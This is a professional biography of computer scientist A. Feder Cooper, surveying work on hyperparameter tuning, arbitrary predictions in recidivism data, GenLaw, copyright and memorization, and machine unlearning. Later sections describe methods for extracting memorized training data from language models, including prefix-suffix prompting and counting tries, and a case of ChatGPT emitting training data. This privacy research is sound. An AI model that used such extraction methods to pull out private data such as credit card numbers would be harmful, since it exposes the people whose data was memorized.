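# A. Feder Cooper: a professional biography

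## From software engineering to a Cornell doctorate, 2016 to 2024

A. Feder Cooper is an assistant professor of computer science at Yale University. Cooper measures how machine-learning systems behave and works with legal scholars on what those measurements mean for copyright, privacy and public policy.

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. Internal numbers called weights, or parameters, determine what it outputs. During training, a computer works through a large collection of examples, the training data, and gradually adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the examples, without a programmer writing the model's rules. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

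### The route into research

Cooper earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and archaeology from Columbia University in 2014, according to the biographical sketch in the doctoral dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), and then worked for several years as a software engineer. Cooper specialized in backend systems, the parts of an online service that users never see. On a personal homepage, Cooper describes building and monitoring large data-processing systems at very big and very small companies.

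Cooper's research grew out of a pastime, tinkering with Facebook's news-feed algorithm. In the introduction to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, Cooper recalls doing this during the 2016 US presidential campaign and finding the feed full of fabricated material from bot farms. Content moderation may have failed, or the system may have been working as intended, since such material may well have brought in clicks. Either way, the algorithm was only part of the problem, along with the platform designers' decisions and the software that carried them out at enormous scale. Cooper drew technical questions from this, such as how to quantify a model's uncertainty, but also questions of law and policy, because a court or an agency would still have to decide what to do with even a perfect measure of uncertainty.

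Cooper then had to choose among law school, a doctorate in machine learning, and doing both, and began the doctorate at Cornell University in 2018. Cooper did not follow through on an earlier plan to attend Harvard Law School, and credits the mentorship of James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor, with making further degrees unnecessary. Cooper arrived with no research experience in computer science, which was rare by then, and wanted to combine machine learning, computer systems and law. Cooper's advisor, Christopher De Sa, who was still junior faculty, thought combining all three was too much and suggested picking two at most.

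Grimmelmann sat on the doctoral committee with Jon Kleinberg and Adrian Sampson. Kleinberg shaped Cooper's thinking about algorithmic fairness, and Cooper first encountered research on reducing arbitrariness in computing through Sampson's field, compilers. Support for the work came from the MacArthur Foundation, the Digital Life Initiative at Cornell Tech, a university fellowship, a runner-up award from the investment firm Two Sigma and several faculty members' grants. Cooper also interned at Microsoft Research and Google Research, and in 2021 MIT named Cooper a "Rising Star" in electrical engineering and computer science.

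### Two verdicts on one optimizer

Before training starts, someone has to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not learn, such as how large a step to take when adjusting the weights. Researchers who want to compare two training algorithms usually try a range of hyperparameters for each, then report which algorithm's best result is better. They often don't explain in their papers why they chose that range.

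*Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the choice of which settings to tune can change which optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights, appears best. The team trained VGG16, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, using three optimizers. Stochastic gradient descent and Heavy Ball apply the same step size to every weight, while Adam adapts the step to each weight. The team first repeated a well-known experiment by Wilson and colleagues, which tuned the step size and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, and Adam performed worse than the other two. When they also tuned epsilon, a constant in Adam's update rule, all three performed about equally well.

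Both set-ups are defensible, and a researcher who had run only one, as is normal, would have published a confident conclusion. A significance test would not have helped, because each experiment's error bars support its conclusion.

The reversal comes from how Adam uses epsilon. Adam divides each step by a running measure of how large recent adjustments to that weight have been, plus epsilon. In the range that Cooper and colleagues eventually used, from 10¹⁰ to 10¹², epsilon is far larger than the running measure, so every weight gets nearly the same divisor and Adam behaves almost like Heavy Ball. One could object that a tie under these conditions reveals little about adaptive methods. That objection concerns which range a fair comparison should search, a question researchers had mostly not debated in print.

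To guard against such reversals, the team imagined a demon, after the one in Descartes, who wants to mislead a reader about which optimizer is better. The demon may run any search with any settings and any random seed, and may throw away results, but it has a limited time budget, t, and cannot rig the random-number generator. It stands in for the worst that luck and wishful thinking could do to an honest researcher. Write Bp for "the reader concludes p", and ◇ₜ for "the demon can reliably bring this about in expected time t". A procedure is safe from deception when

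¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p)

This means that if the demon can get the reader to believe p, it must not be able to get the reader to believe the opposite by searching differently. The two Adam experiments together break this rule. The notation comes from modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. Cooper and colleagues preferred it to statistics because researchers do not draw their search ranges from any probability distribution.

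A skeptical reader can guard against the demon by concluding p only if a naive reader would conclude p from the same results and the demon could not, within time t, have led the naive reader to not-p. The skeptic then accepts p only if the demon cannot lead the naive reader to not-p, and accepts not-p only if the naive reader has concluded not-p, which requires that the demon can. These conditions contradict each other, so the demon cannot lead the skeptic to both p and not-p.

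Nobody can check directly everything a demon might do, however, so the team also proved a usable version for random search, which tries hyperparameters at random. The researcher runs K × R trials, splits them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. Provided that the permitted search distributions differ by no more than a fixed amount, γ, the protection holds when

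R ≥ √(t · e^(γK) / K)

The number of groups grows with the square root of the demon's time, so an honest researcher can guard against a demon with far more computing power. The number also grows exponentially with γK, so the guarantee takes little computation only when the groups are small or the permitted distributions are close together.

To test this on the Adam question, the team ran each optimizer 200 times, then drew 11 results and took the majority verdict, repeating the draw 10,000 times. About 79% of the draws went against the claim that stochastic gradient descent beats Adam, and 83% went against the same claim for Heavy Ball. A reader who demands 75% agreement would reject both claims, one who demands 80% would reject only the Heavy Ball claim, and one who demands 90% would conclude nothing. The experiment illustrates the defense, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it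 because the theorem requires unanimity rather than a majority. The defense guarantees only that a reader will not accept contradictory conclusions within the time budget, not that the conclusions about any optimizer are true.

### Coin flips in recidivism prediction

People choose hyperparameter ranges, but training also depends on chance, through the particular sample of data a model learns from. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied how this chance affects individual people. Their best-known example uses COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants on which researchers train models to predict whether someone will reoffend. Courts can use such predictions when deciding on bail.

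Fairness researchers typically trained one model, or a handful, on such data and compared error rates between demographic groups. Cooper and colleagues instead trained many models, each on a slightly different training set made by randomly resampling the data, so that they could compare the models' predictions for the same person. Cooper's dissertation describes a version with 100 random forests, a type of model that combines many decision trees. All 100 make the same prediction about one defendant, but for another, 50 predict a new crime and 50 do not. Both are real people in the dataset, and the second one's prediction depends entirely on which of the 100 models is used.

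Self-consistency turns this into a number: the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a given person. If B₀ models predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes", out of B in total, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B·(B − 1))

The fraction is the share of pairs of models that disagree. For the first defendant it is zero, so self-consistency is 1. For the second it is 5,000 / 9,900, so self-consistency is 0.495, which approaches 0.5 as the number of models grows. A split of 80 to 20 gives 0.68. The scale runs from about 0.5, a coin flip, to 1, full agreement. Self-consistency does not measure accuracy, since 100 models can agree and all be wrong. It also does not use the recorded outcome, which is convenient where the records may reflect discrimination.

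With 101 random forests, about half the COMPAS test cases scored below 0.7. Cooper says about 20% were effectively coin flips, while the figure in the paper with Lee is "nearly one-quarter". The team got almost the same curve on each of ten different splits of the data, so the proportion of arbitrary predictions is stable even though the predictions themselves vary. Cooper calls them "predictably and consistently arbitrary". The researchers trained their own models on the COMPAS data, so the 20% is not an error rate for the commercial risk-scoring tool of the same name, but it is a good reason not to use a single random forest trained on those data in bail decisions.

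In COMPAS, predictions were about equally arbitrary for the racial groups the team compared. In Old Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, predictions were noticeably more arbitrary for men than for women.

The usual remedy for unstable models is to take a majority vote among them, which doesn't help a person on whom they split evenly. Cooper and colleagues therefore added a rule to make no prediction when self-consistency falls below a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.75, which requires about 86 of 100 models to agree. On COMPAS with random forests, the rule would leave almost half the cases undecided. A second version, which builds each voting model from an earlier round of voting, abstains less but makes more errors. On Old Adult, individual models were wrong in 17% of cases on average, while the simple version was wrong in 8% of the cases it decided. The error rate among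 the cases it left undecided was close to 40%. Many of those people would have received a wrong prediction, but someone still has to decide their cases.

The team had not expected the effect on fairness. Researchers have developed many tools for narrowing gaps in error rates between groups, and they test them on these same datasets. Cooper and colleagues found that once they accounted for arbitrariness, the gaps were close to zero in nearly every task, before they applied any of those tools. One example is the false positive rate on COMPAS, the share of non-reoffenders whom a model flagged. Averaged over many logistic regression models, a simpler type, the gap between white and non-white defendants was 2.1 percentage points. It was 3.0 with the simple abstaining version and 1.8 with the second version.

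So the COMPAS gap was already small on average before any abstaining. Individual models had very different error rates for the two groups, but the differences mostly canceled out. A study that trains only a few models can therefore report a large disparity, or a successful fix for one, by chance. Small datasets make this worse, but the team also found small gaps in New York mortgage records with 244,107 examples. Old Adult was one of two exceptions, with a gap in false negatives between men and women of 6.3 points, which simple abstention reduced to 4.1.

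Cooper and colleagues added that real violations of fairness still matter and that they were criticizing how the field measures them. This caveat is necessary because an institution deploys one model, not the average of a hundred, and that model may treat two groups very differently. The result is a strong criticism of benchmark studies, but it offers much less reassurance about any particular system in use. The paper received an honorable mention for best student paper at AAAI 2024, a major AI conference.

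Cooper applied the same concern to legal theory in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022). Some scholars treat software as a kind of law because its if-then rules fix outcomes in advance. In machine learning, both the "if" and the "then" become fuzzy. Courts also produce inconsistent results, but those count as defects in law and people have ways to contest them, whereas machine learning relies on randomness to work.

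### Speed against accuracy

Cooper's other original theme was how to make algorithms faster without making them unreliable. Zhang, Cooper and De Sa (2020), in *Asymptotically Optimal Exact Minibatch Metropolis-Hastings*, worked on a method that estimates uncertainty by sampling many plausible models and checking each against the whole dataset. Most shortcuts that check only a subset can introduce arbitrarily large errors. The team's algorithm, TunaMH, avoids these errors with subsets close to the smallest that any exact and fast method of this kind could use. *Coordinating Distributed Example Orders for Provably Accelerated Training* (2023) took a way of ordering examples that beats random shuffling and extended it to parallel training, though the gain appears only after several passes through the data. Cooper also brought the trade-off between speed and accuracy to policymakers, working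 with Karen Levy, a Cornell scholar of information science and law. Cooper, Levy and De Sa (2020) pointed out in *Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-Offs and Accountability in Distributed ML Systems* that law already makes this trade-off, since statutes of limitations and speedy-trial rules both give up some fact-finding to get cases settled. Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, applied the idea to self-driving cars. One camera may detect a pedestrian before another does, and the car must act before it has fully reconciled the two views. The US road-safety regulator lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles and relies mainly on recalls afterward. Cooper and Levy wanted it to have tools, including better crash records, for telling an engineer's choice of speed over accuracy from a software bug or a broken part.

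### The dissertation

Cooper completed *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* in June 2024. It has three parts, on arbitrariness, scalable algorithms and the evaluation of generative AI (systems that produce text or images). Each part has two technical chapters and one on law and policy. Cooper argues that reliable measurement and legal questions are "two complementary sides of the same research vision", and offers the chapters as a proof by example. Some chapters support this claim better than others. Self-consistency is a strong example because, although it is a statistic, the legal idea of due process gives a reason to care whether two training runs agree about one defendant. The proofs about sampling are a weaker example because they don't depend on the law.

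Cooper had not originally planned the third part. In the summer of 2020, Cooper was comparing OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and noticed that GPT-3, the newer one, wrote much better. OpenAI had also trained it on far more text, much of it probably under copyright. Cooper guessed that some later model would be good enough to sell to the public and would then cause havoc in intellectual property law. Knowing little about the subject, Cooper enrolled in a course on it at the law school that fall. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two years later. Cooper spent the last year of the doctorate on generative AI and copyright, much of it with Grimmelmann and other collaborators in GenLaw, a research community Cooper had helped found.

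## GenLaw and the work with legal scholars, 2023 to 2024

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Cooper realized that people would no longer need to be told why machine learning, law and policy should be studied together. Many were now using a product that raised questions in all three. Copyright owners were soon suing AI companies, and those cases would require lawyers who understood how the models worked, as well as engineers who knew what mattered in court.

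### The workshops

Cooper and Katherine Lee, a machine-learning researcher at Cornell and Google DeepMind, founded GenLaw to bring machine-learning researchers and legal scholars together. The articles they wrote with James Grimmelmann, the law professor on Cooper's doctoral committee, list only Lee and Cooper as co-founders. Grimmelmann's title was researcher at the GenLaw Center. Eight people organized the first workshop: Lee, Cooper, Grimmelmann, Niloofar Mireshghallah, David Mimno, Madiha Zahrah Choksi, Deep Ganguli and Ludwig Schubert.

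The GenLaw workshop took place in Honolulu on July 29 and 30, 2023, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. The first day was public, with lectures, panels and posters. On the second, about forty people met off-site for roundtables, mostly about intellectual property and privacy under US law. The contributors included Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, and Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School, who wrote an article with Cooper in 2026. Others came from OpenAI, Microsoft and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

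Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, concluded that the field needed a shared vocabulary, a clearer account of what generative AI can do that other software cannot, a map of the legal issues, and a research agenda. The need for a vocabulary had become obvious at the roundtables. Engineers use "pre-training" for the early, general-purpose phase of training, when a model picks up most of what it will later draw on, but the legal scholars had assumed it meant preparing the data before any training began. A lawyer who made that mistake would overlook the step in which a model can memorize a book. Many of the engineers, in turn, did not know that "harm" has a specific meaning in law. The group therefore compiled a glossary.

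Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic sponsored the workshop, along with Schmidt Futures, Cornell Law School and ML Collective. Several of these companies were, or would soon be, defendants in copyright suits over generative AI. Cooper's affiliations in the report include Google Research and Cornell. According to a notice in the report, the contributors and their organizations do not necessarily endorse all of its claims. The funding is worth disclosing, but those companies' lawyers were not arguing for one of Cooper's main conclusions from this period, that a model can be a copy of works in its training data.

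The GenLaw Center co-hosted a second workshop in Washington on April 15, 2024, about the gap between what tests of generative AI can establish and what policymakers want from them. Topics included privacy, watermarks and tracing outputs back to training data. Cooper and Lee opened the third workshop, in Vienna in July 2024. Grimmelmann (2024) attended remotely and live-blogged it in *GenLaw 2024*. The program was much more European, with several talks on the EU's AI Act.

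After Honolulu, Cooper and colleagues announced they were turning GenLaw into a nonprofit. By spring 2024, the center's stated work was mainly developing metrics and measurement methods for generative AI, but it also included workshops and teaching. Cooper still held the title of co-founder in March 2025, after taking posts at Microsoft Research and Stanford.

### Eight stages

People often ask whether generative AI infringes copyright. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, replied that the question is too coarse to answer, because many different people make choices on the way from a creative work to a model's output. They divided that route, which they called the generative-AI supply chain, into eight stages. A photograph of a cat might pass through them like this:

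1. A photographer takes the picture and normally owns the copyright in it.
2. Someone saves or scans it as a digital file, which can already amount to making a copy.
3. Someone else gathers the file into a training dataset, often by scraping websites. The dataset may hold copies of millions of works, and the person who compiled it may never train a model.
4. A developer trains a base model on the dataset. The developer copies the picture in order to train on it, and the finished model may also be a copy if it has memorized the picture.
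5. The same developer, or another company, fine-tunes the model for a narrower job. A second company adds its own data and may also inherit whatever the base model has memorized.
6. A company publishes the weights or builds the model into a service. Publishing them gives everyone who downloads the model whatever it has memorized, while a service can put filters around it.
7. A user types a prompt, and the output may resemble the photograph. The user, the service and the developer are now all candidates for responsibility.
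8. Developers align the model, using people's ratings to adjust how it behaves. They can use this stage to make copying less likely.

The order is loose. Alignment often comes before release, and developers feed what they learn from users back into earlier stages.

Lee and colleagues then went through the steps of a typical copyright lawsuit, from authorship to remedies. They asked which artifact might infringe, who the infringer might be, and when the infringement would happen. Suppose a user gets back the cat photograph almost unchanged. The output may infringe from the moment the service generates it, and a court would have to decide whether the user or the company had made the copy. The dataset may have infringed years earlier, when its compiler copied the file, even if no user ever receives the photograph. The model may have infringed by the end of its training.

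The answers also depend on one another. Copyright law can hold one party liable for another's infringement, so a company's liability may depend on what users type into its service. Many AI companies rely on fair use, a US defense that permits some unlicensed copying after a court weighs factors such as the copying's purpose and its effect on the market. Whether an output qualifies can depend on how the training data was assembled several stages earlier.

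Lee and colleagues described the options open to courts, from no liability to shutting generative AI down, but did not say who should be liable. They also warned that fair use would not resolve every problem. The article runs to about 150 pages and covers fourteen legal topics, but it does not give judges a rule to apply. It is more useful for checking arguments that treat "the AI" as a single act by one company at one time.

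### CommonCanvas

Cooper also worked on CommonCanvas, an image generator that shows how hard it is to keep unlicensed works out of a supply chain. Aaron Gokaslan, Cooper, Jasmine Collins and colleagues trained it on photographs with Creative Commons licenses, which let other people reuse a work on stated conditions. They wanted to reduce the memorization of unlicensed copyrighted works. Such a model learns from pairs of pictures and captions, but the photographs lacked suitable captions. The team used another model to write them, and that model's developers had trained it partly on copyrighted images. In the dissertation, Cooper compares CommonCanvas with Stable Diffusion 2, a well-known image generator.

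The captioning model has its own supply chain. If its developers infringed copyright by training it, they did so before CommonCanvas existed, and the infringement involved their own dataset and model. CommonCanvas received only short descriptions from the captioning model. A phrase such as "a cat asleep on a sofa" carries almost none of a photographer's creative choices, so a claim that CommonCanvas copied the pictures used to train the captioning model looks weak. CommonCanvas still depended indirectly on unlicensed work, because the captioning model was trained on it.

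The licensed photographs also raise a problem, because some Creative Commons licenses require anyone who adapts a work to share the result on the same terms. At the Vienna workshop, Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar, pointed out that if traces of such works remain in a trained model, its developer might have to share the model on those terms.

The licenses did not keep famous characters out either. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that a version of CommonCanvas produced recognizable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man when prompted for them. The paper stresses that the training images were all Creative Commons photographs, but it also reproduces some labeled Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse. One likely explanation is that people photograph costumes and toys. A photographer can license such a photograph, but not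 the character in it.

### A definition of memorization

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023. Its lawyers showed that GPT-4, given the opening of a Times article, could continue with hundreds of words nearly identical to the original. OpenAI called this misuse and said that ordinary users did not behave that way. The two sides also meant different things by "memorize", a confusion that Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) tried to clear up in *The Files are in the Computer*. They presented the essay at Chicago-Kent Law Review's *AI Disrupting Law Online Symposium* (2024) and revised it in March 2025 for the journal's *AI Disrupting Law* issue (2025). The essay's title comes from the film *Zoolander*.

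Under their definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial part of that piece.

"Could reconstruct" covers any method, including one nobody has discovered yet. Cooper and Grimmelmann draw an analogy to the scrolls that Vesuvius buried in 79 CE, which contained their text for centuries before scholars learned to read it with scans and machine learning.

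"Near-exact" allows small differences. Researchers at Google DeepMind prompted Stable Diffusion with the name Ann Graham Lotz and got back a photograph of her from the training data, a little grainier and slightly shifted. Studies of text are often stricter. In one example, a model continued an encyclopedia entry on a venomous sea snail word for word for two sentences, then wrote "Description" where the original has "Distribution". The test required fifty matching tokens, so this output did not count as a successful extraction.

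A common threshold for a "substantial" part is fifty tokens, or about 25 words, which is long enough to make coincidence very unlikely. It is not a legal threshold, though. One US court held that "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe the film's copyright, while another held that the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant" had no copyright protection.

Finally, the copy must be of a specific piece of training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann reprint a user's ChatGPT pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, England. No such scene exists in the films, so the model must have combined things it had learned separately. The pictures may still infringe the copyright in the character, but they are not memorization. The same is true of new Spider-Man scenes from CommonCanvas.

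In the 2023 workshop report, Cooper and colleagues had treated "memorization" and "regurgitation" as roughly interchangeable. Cooper and Grimmelmann now separated them. Memorization happens during training and leaves the memorized material in the weights, while regurgitation happens later, when the model outputs that material. Regurgitation counts as extraction if the user was trying to make it happen. A model can therefore hold a memorized work that no user ever sees, much as Google keeps complete scans of books but permanently withholds some pages from its search results. Cooper was also on the team that showed in late 2023 that ChatGPT could emit training data, although OpenAI had said that it trained its models to avoid this. On Cooper and Grimmelmann's account, ChatGPT had memorized the text all along, and the researchers found a way to extract it.

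### Whether a model is a copy

The distinction affects who did the copying. The user who wrote the prompt looks responsible if copying happens only when a model produces an output. But if the model is already a copy when training ends, its developer made that copy, whatever users do afterward. Cooper and Grimmelmann noticed that in one lawsuit Anthropic's lawyers used variations on "extraction" four times and "regurgitate" once, but never "memorization".

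They base their argument for the second view on the US Copyright Act, which defines a copy as a material object, such as a disc with a film on it, from which someone can perceive or reproduce a work, directly or with a machine. If a user can get a long passage of a Times article out of a model without having typed it in, the passage must have been in the model, since it could not have come from anywhere else, and so the model is legally a copy of that passage.

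The economist Tyler Cowen had mocked this line of thought. With a precise enough way of measuring a toothpick and translating the result, Cowen wrote, one could find that day's New York Times in it, so perhaps the Times should sue the toothpick company. Cooper and Grimmelmann answered that all of the information in Cowen's example comes from the instructions. To illustrate, they asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening lines of a *Star Trek* series, and then a parody about a diner they had just made up. It repeated both perfectly, so its repeating the *Star Trek* lines is not evidence of memorization. In the Times examples, however, the model supplied text that was missing from the prompt. This seems to meet Cowen's objection, because nobody can extract an arbitrary text from a model in this way.

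Samuelson objected that models "do not generally contain recognizable expressions". Cooper and Grimmelmann agreed that nobody could recognize a comic strip in a printout of a model's weights, but replied that the same is true of the numbers in an image file. Copyright law faced a similar problem with player pianos. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that piano rolls were not copies of the music on them, because the rolls were parts of a machine. Congress changed the law the next year.

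They conceded another difference between models and image files: a computer can list the files on a disk and open any of them, but a model's weights overlap in what they encode, and nobody can list the works it has memorized or locate one in the weights. They considered this irrelevant under the Act, because a copy is any object from which someone can retrieve the work.

Another legal scholar, Oren Bracha, has described what models learn as patterns, which copyright does not protect. Cooper and Grimmelmann replied that a pattern can be as general as the width of a video frame or as specific as the fact that "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of a Douglas Adams novel. They argued that a model that learns enough such specific patterns has learned the novel.

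The argument is harder to apply because the same prompt can produce a memorized passage on one try and something else on the next. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare the model to a jukebox that plays the chosen record only half the time but still contains it. But a program that emits random letters has a tiny chance of producing *A Tale of Two Cities*, even though it doesn't contain the novel. They therefore require the probability of producing a work to be high enough to rule out coincidence, and leave it to courts to draw any further lines. Their reading of the Act is most open to dispute here, because a court could accept their definition and still doubt that a work "can be perceived" in a model if extracting it takes thousands of attempts.

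Even if a model is a copy, it may be a lawful one. The memorized work may be out of copyright or under license, or the copying may be fair use, and courts have often excused copies that a computer system stores but never shows to users. Cooper and Grimmelmann think fair use is a better ground for clearing a developer than denying that the model is a copy. A court could also treat the model as an infringing copy even if it rarely regurgitates anything. The Times has asked for the destruction of OpenAI's GPT models. Its case is still undecided. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reported in November 2026 that the parties had asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule on fair use without a trial, and that Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

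Nicholas Carlini, who led much of the research on extraction, has urged caution about using that research in these cases, because he and his colleagues designed their experiments to study privacy. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite his warning. They make no claim about how much any particular model has memorized, and say the amount depends on the model and on how researchers test it.

In Vienna, Cooper asked a panel whether people cared too much about memorization. Kyle Lo, who builds training datasets for language models, answered that it was simplistic to think only regurgitation mattered, since a model that imitated an author's style perfectly could also do harm. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorization excludes style, so it does not cover this kind of imitation.

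## Microsoft Research and Stanford: unlearning and memorized books, 2024 to 2025

After the doctorate, Cooper worked full-time as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. Cooper was there by November 2024 and stayed until December 2025. At the same time, Cooper had a postdoctoral affiliation with Stanford, in the groups of computer scientist Percy Liang and Daniel Ho of the law school. That affiliation continued after Cooper left Microsoft. Cooper, Liang and Ho co-wrote the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* with others, according to Liang's Stanford publication list.

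At Microsoft, Cooper worked with Hanna Wallach, Alexandra Chouldechova and others on how to evaluate generative AI. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) argued that social scientists already face similar problems when they measure concepts like democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. In a longer version, *Position* (2025), they separated four levels: the broad idea, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements. AI researchers often skip the explicit definition. Someone measuring regurgitation, for example, has to decide whether 30 matching tokens are enough or 50, and whether a translation counts. If those choices appear only in code, a lawyer or an author can't easily challenge them. Wallach and colleagues answered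 several objections and agreed that the framework takes a lot of work, but they didn't test whether it produces better evaluations.

### Removing and suppressing

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, lets people demand that a company delete their personal data. AI researchers often assume that this covers models trained on the data, though experts still dispute this. A company can delete a row from a database, but it can't find one person's data among a model's weights, and destroying a whole model over one person's objection would be extreme. Machine unlearning began as a search for a way to remove the influence of specific data from a trained model without destroying the model. With generative AI, researchers also began using the term for stopping a model from producing specific content.

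In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Bogen, Cooper and colleagues argue that researchers and policymakers confuse these two aims. The paper grew out of conversations around GenLaw's Washington workshop, and a version appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in 2025. Cooper and Katherine Lee led the project, and the paper's latest version has 37 authors. The paper sets aside whether a model's weights are a copy, a question on which its authors had not all agreed.

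The surest way to remove data is to take it out of the training set and train a new model from scratch. The removed data can't have affected the new model's weights, so researchers judge other removal methods by how closely they match this result. But retraining a large model is often prohibitively expensive. Some methods reduce the cost by redoing only part of the training, but a developer usually has to plan for them before training begins, so they can't usually be applied to a finished model such as Meta's Llama 3. Suppression is cheaper. A developer trains the model further to make the unwanted content less likely, or puts a filter between the model and the user.

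Suppressing a model's outputs is no substitute for removing data. If someone asks a company to remove their phone number and the company only adds a filter, the number may still be in the model's weights, which would probably not satisfy a law that requires removal. The filter may even need its own record of the number to block it. Similarly, the developer of a filter for Spider-Man has to give it information about what Spider-Man looks like.

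Removing content from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will stop producing it. A model retrained without the phone number might still generate it, because it learned what phone numbers look like from other people's numbers. CommonCanvas shows that deleting every unlicensed picture of Spider-Man wouldn't be enough either. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue might work, but it would also remove a lot of material that nobody had asked to remove.

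A model's outputs also depend on what the user types. Suppose a company retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of many similar people. A user who enters that person's address and a few other details may get a correct guess about the person's health, because the model combines the prompt with patterns in everyone else's data. The information a model contains thus differs from what it can produce, yet researchers usually test unlearning just by prompting the model and looking at its answers.

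A change to the model also cannot control what people do with its outputs. The same picture of Spider-Man could be a lawful parody or a replacement for the original, depending on how someone uses it. The danger is greater in chemistry, where a user who already has most of a recipe for a toxic molecule may need only one innocuous detail to complete it.

The last mismatch is that blocking or removing content can affect content that wasn't targeted. Blocking Spider-Man may also block parodies and other superheroes in red and blue, and removing one set of facts can change a model's answers about apparently unrelated ones.

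Retraining is also a poor way to prove copying in court. A defendant might train a new model without the plaintiff's book, get a similar output, and argue that the book wasn't the cause, but other copies or adaptations of the book may remain in the training data. A different output would also be weak evidence for the plaintiff, because two models trained on identical data can behave differently.

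Bogen and colleagues advise policymakers to identify which aim a particular law has. In 2019, for example, the EU's top court let Google meet a request to be forgotten by suppressing links in its European search results, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. If a company has made reasonable efforts, Bogen and colleagues want regulators to examine the steps it took rather than seek massive fines because a model can still produce something similar. They also warn against expecting a model that can do "everything but X". Their advice is realistic about the technology, but it also suits AI companies, where many of the authors worked, and leaves judges and regulators to decide what counts as reasonable.

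Researchers who develop unlearning methods have mostly accepted the distinction, but they disagree on what to call the two aims. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which presents a way to delete data exactly from billion-parameter language models, cites the warning by Cooper and colleagues and agrees that exact deletion and changed behavior are separate questions. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) proposes keeping "unlearning" for the deletion of specified data, with a retrained model as the standard. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), by Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, instead calls that "untraining" and reserves "unlearning" for removing the whole category of material that the specified data came from. Triantafillou also co-authored Cooper's paper.

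Others have questioned the retraining standard itself. According to *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026), an attacker who controls a few participants can, for some tasks, reconstruct essentially all the training data, even if the company retrains perfectly after every deletion. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) traces the problem to the definition, under which perfect retraining determines the outputs but doesn't limit what they reveal.

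### Counting the tries

Whether a developer has suppressed a text well enough depends partly on how many tries it takes to extract it, but the usual test gives only a yes or a no. A researcher splits a passage from the training data, often 100 tokens long, into a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each. The researcher enters the prefix, and the model continues it by always choosing the most probable next token. If the continuation matches the suffix exactly, the passage counts as extracted.

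However, many public models choose randomly among the probable tokens, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), by Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues including Cooper, gives an example of why this matters. On one passage, Pythia 12B, an open-weight model, ranked the correct token first 36 times in a row and then ranked it second, so the usual test recorded a failure. With random choice, the model would produce the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

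To find such cases, the team multiplied the probabilities of the suffix's tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the model's probability for the first token of the suffix given the prefix, p₂ is its probability for the second token given the prefix and the first token, and so on. A researcher who can see these probabilities can compute p in a single pass, without generating text, and count the passage as extracted if p reaches a chosen threshold.

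On average it takes 1/p tries to get the suffix. If p is 0.5, that means about 2 tries, and if p is 0.002, about 500. The chance of getting it at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

so 500 tries at p = 0.002 succeed only about 63% of the time, and a 95% chance takes about 1,500. Hayes and colleagues deliberately didn't recommend a threshold. A stock phrase may not matter even if it comes out every time, while a credit card number may be worth many tries to a thief who can check which ones are real.

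The team tested 10,000 passages from the emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. The usual test extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, but enough tries would extract 9%. The new measure also reversed a comparison between two models of similar size, much as tuning one more setting had done in Cooper's optimizer experiments. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B by the usual test but less by the new measure, however many tries a user had.

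With enough tries, a model could also produce a passage by luck, so the team ran the same test on emails that Pythia hadn't trained on. In 500,000 tries, only 0.3% of these had a 90% chance of being produced, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. However, the unseen emails came from a spam dataset, so they weren't a close match for office mail.

### Two hundred books

A percentage for a whole dataset is of limited use to a court, which has to decide whether someone copied a particular work. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore applied the measure to individual books. They took 200 from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that Meta used to train its Llama models. They picked half at random and half by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing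 Meta.

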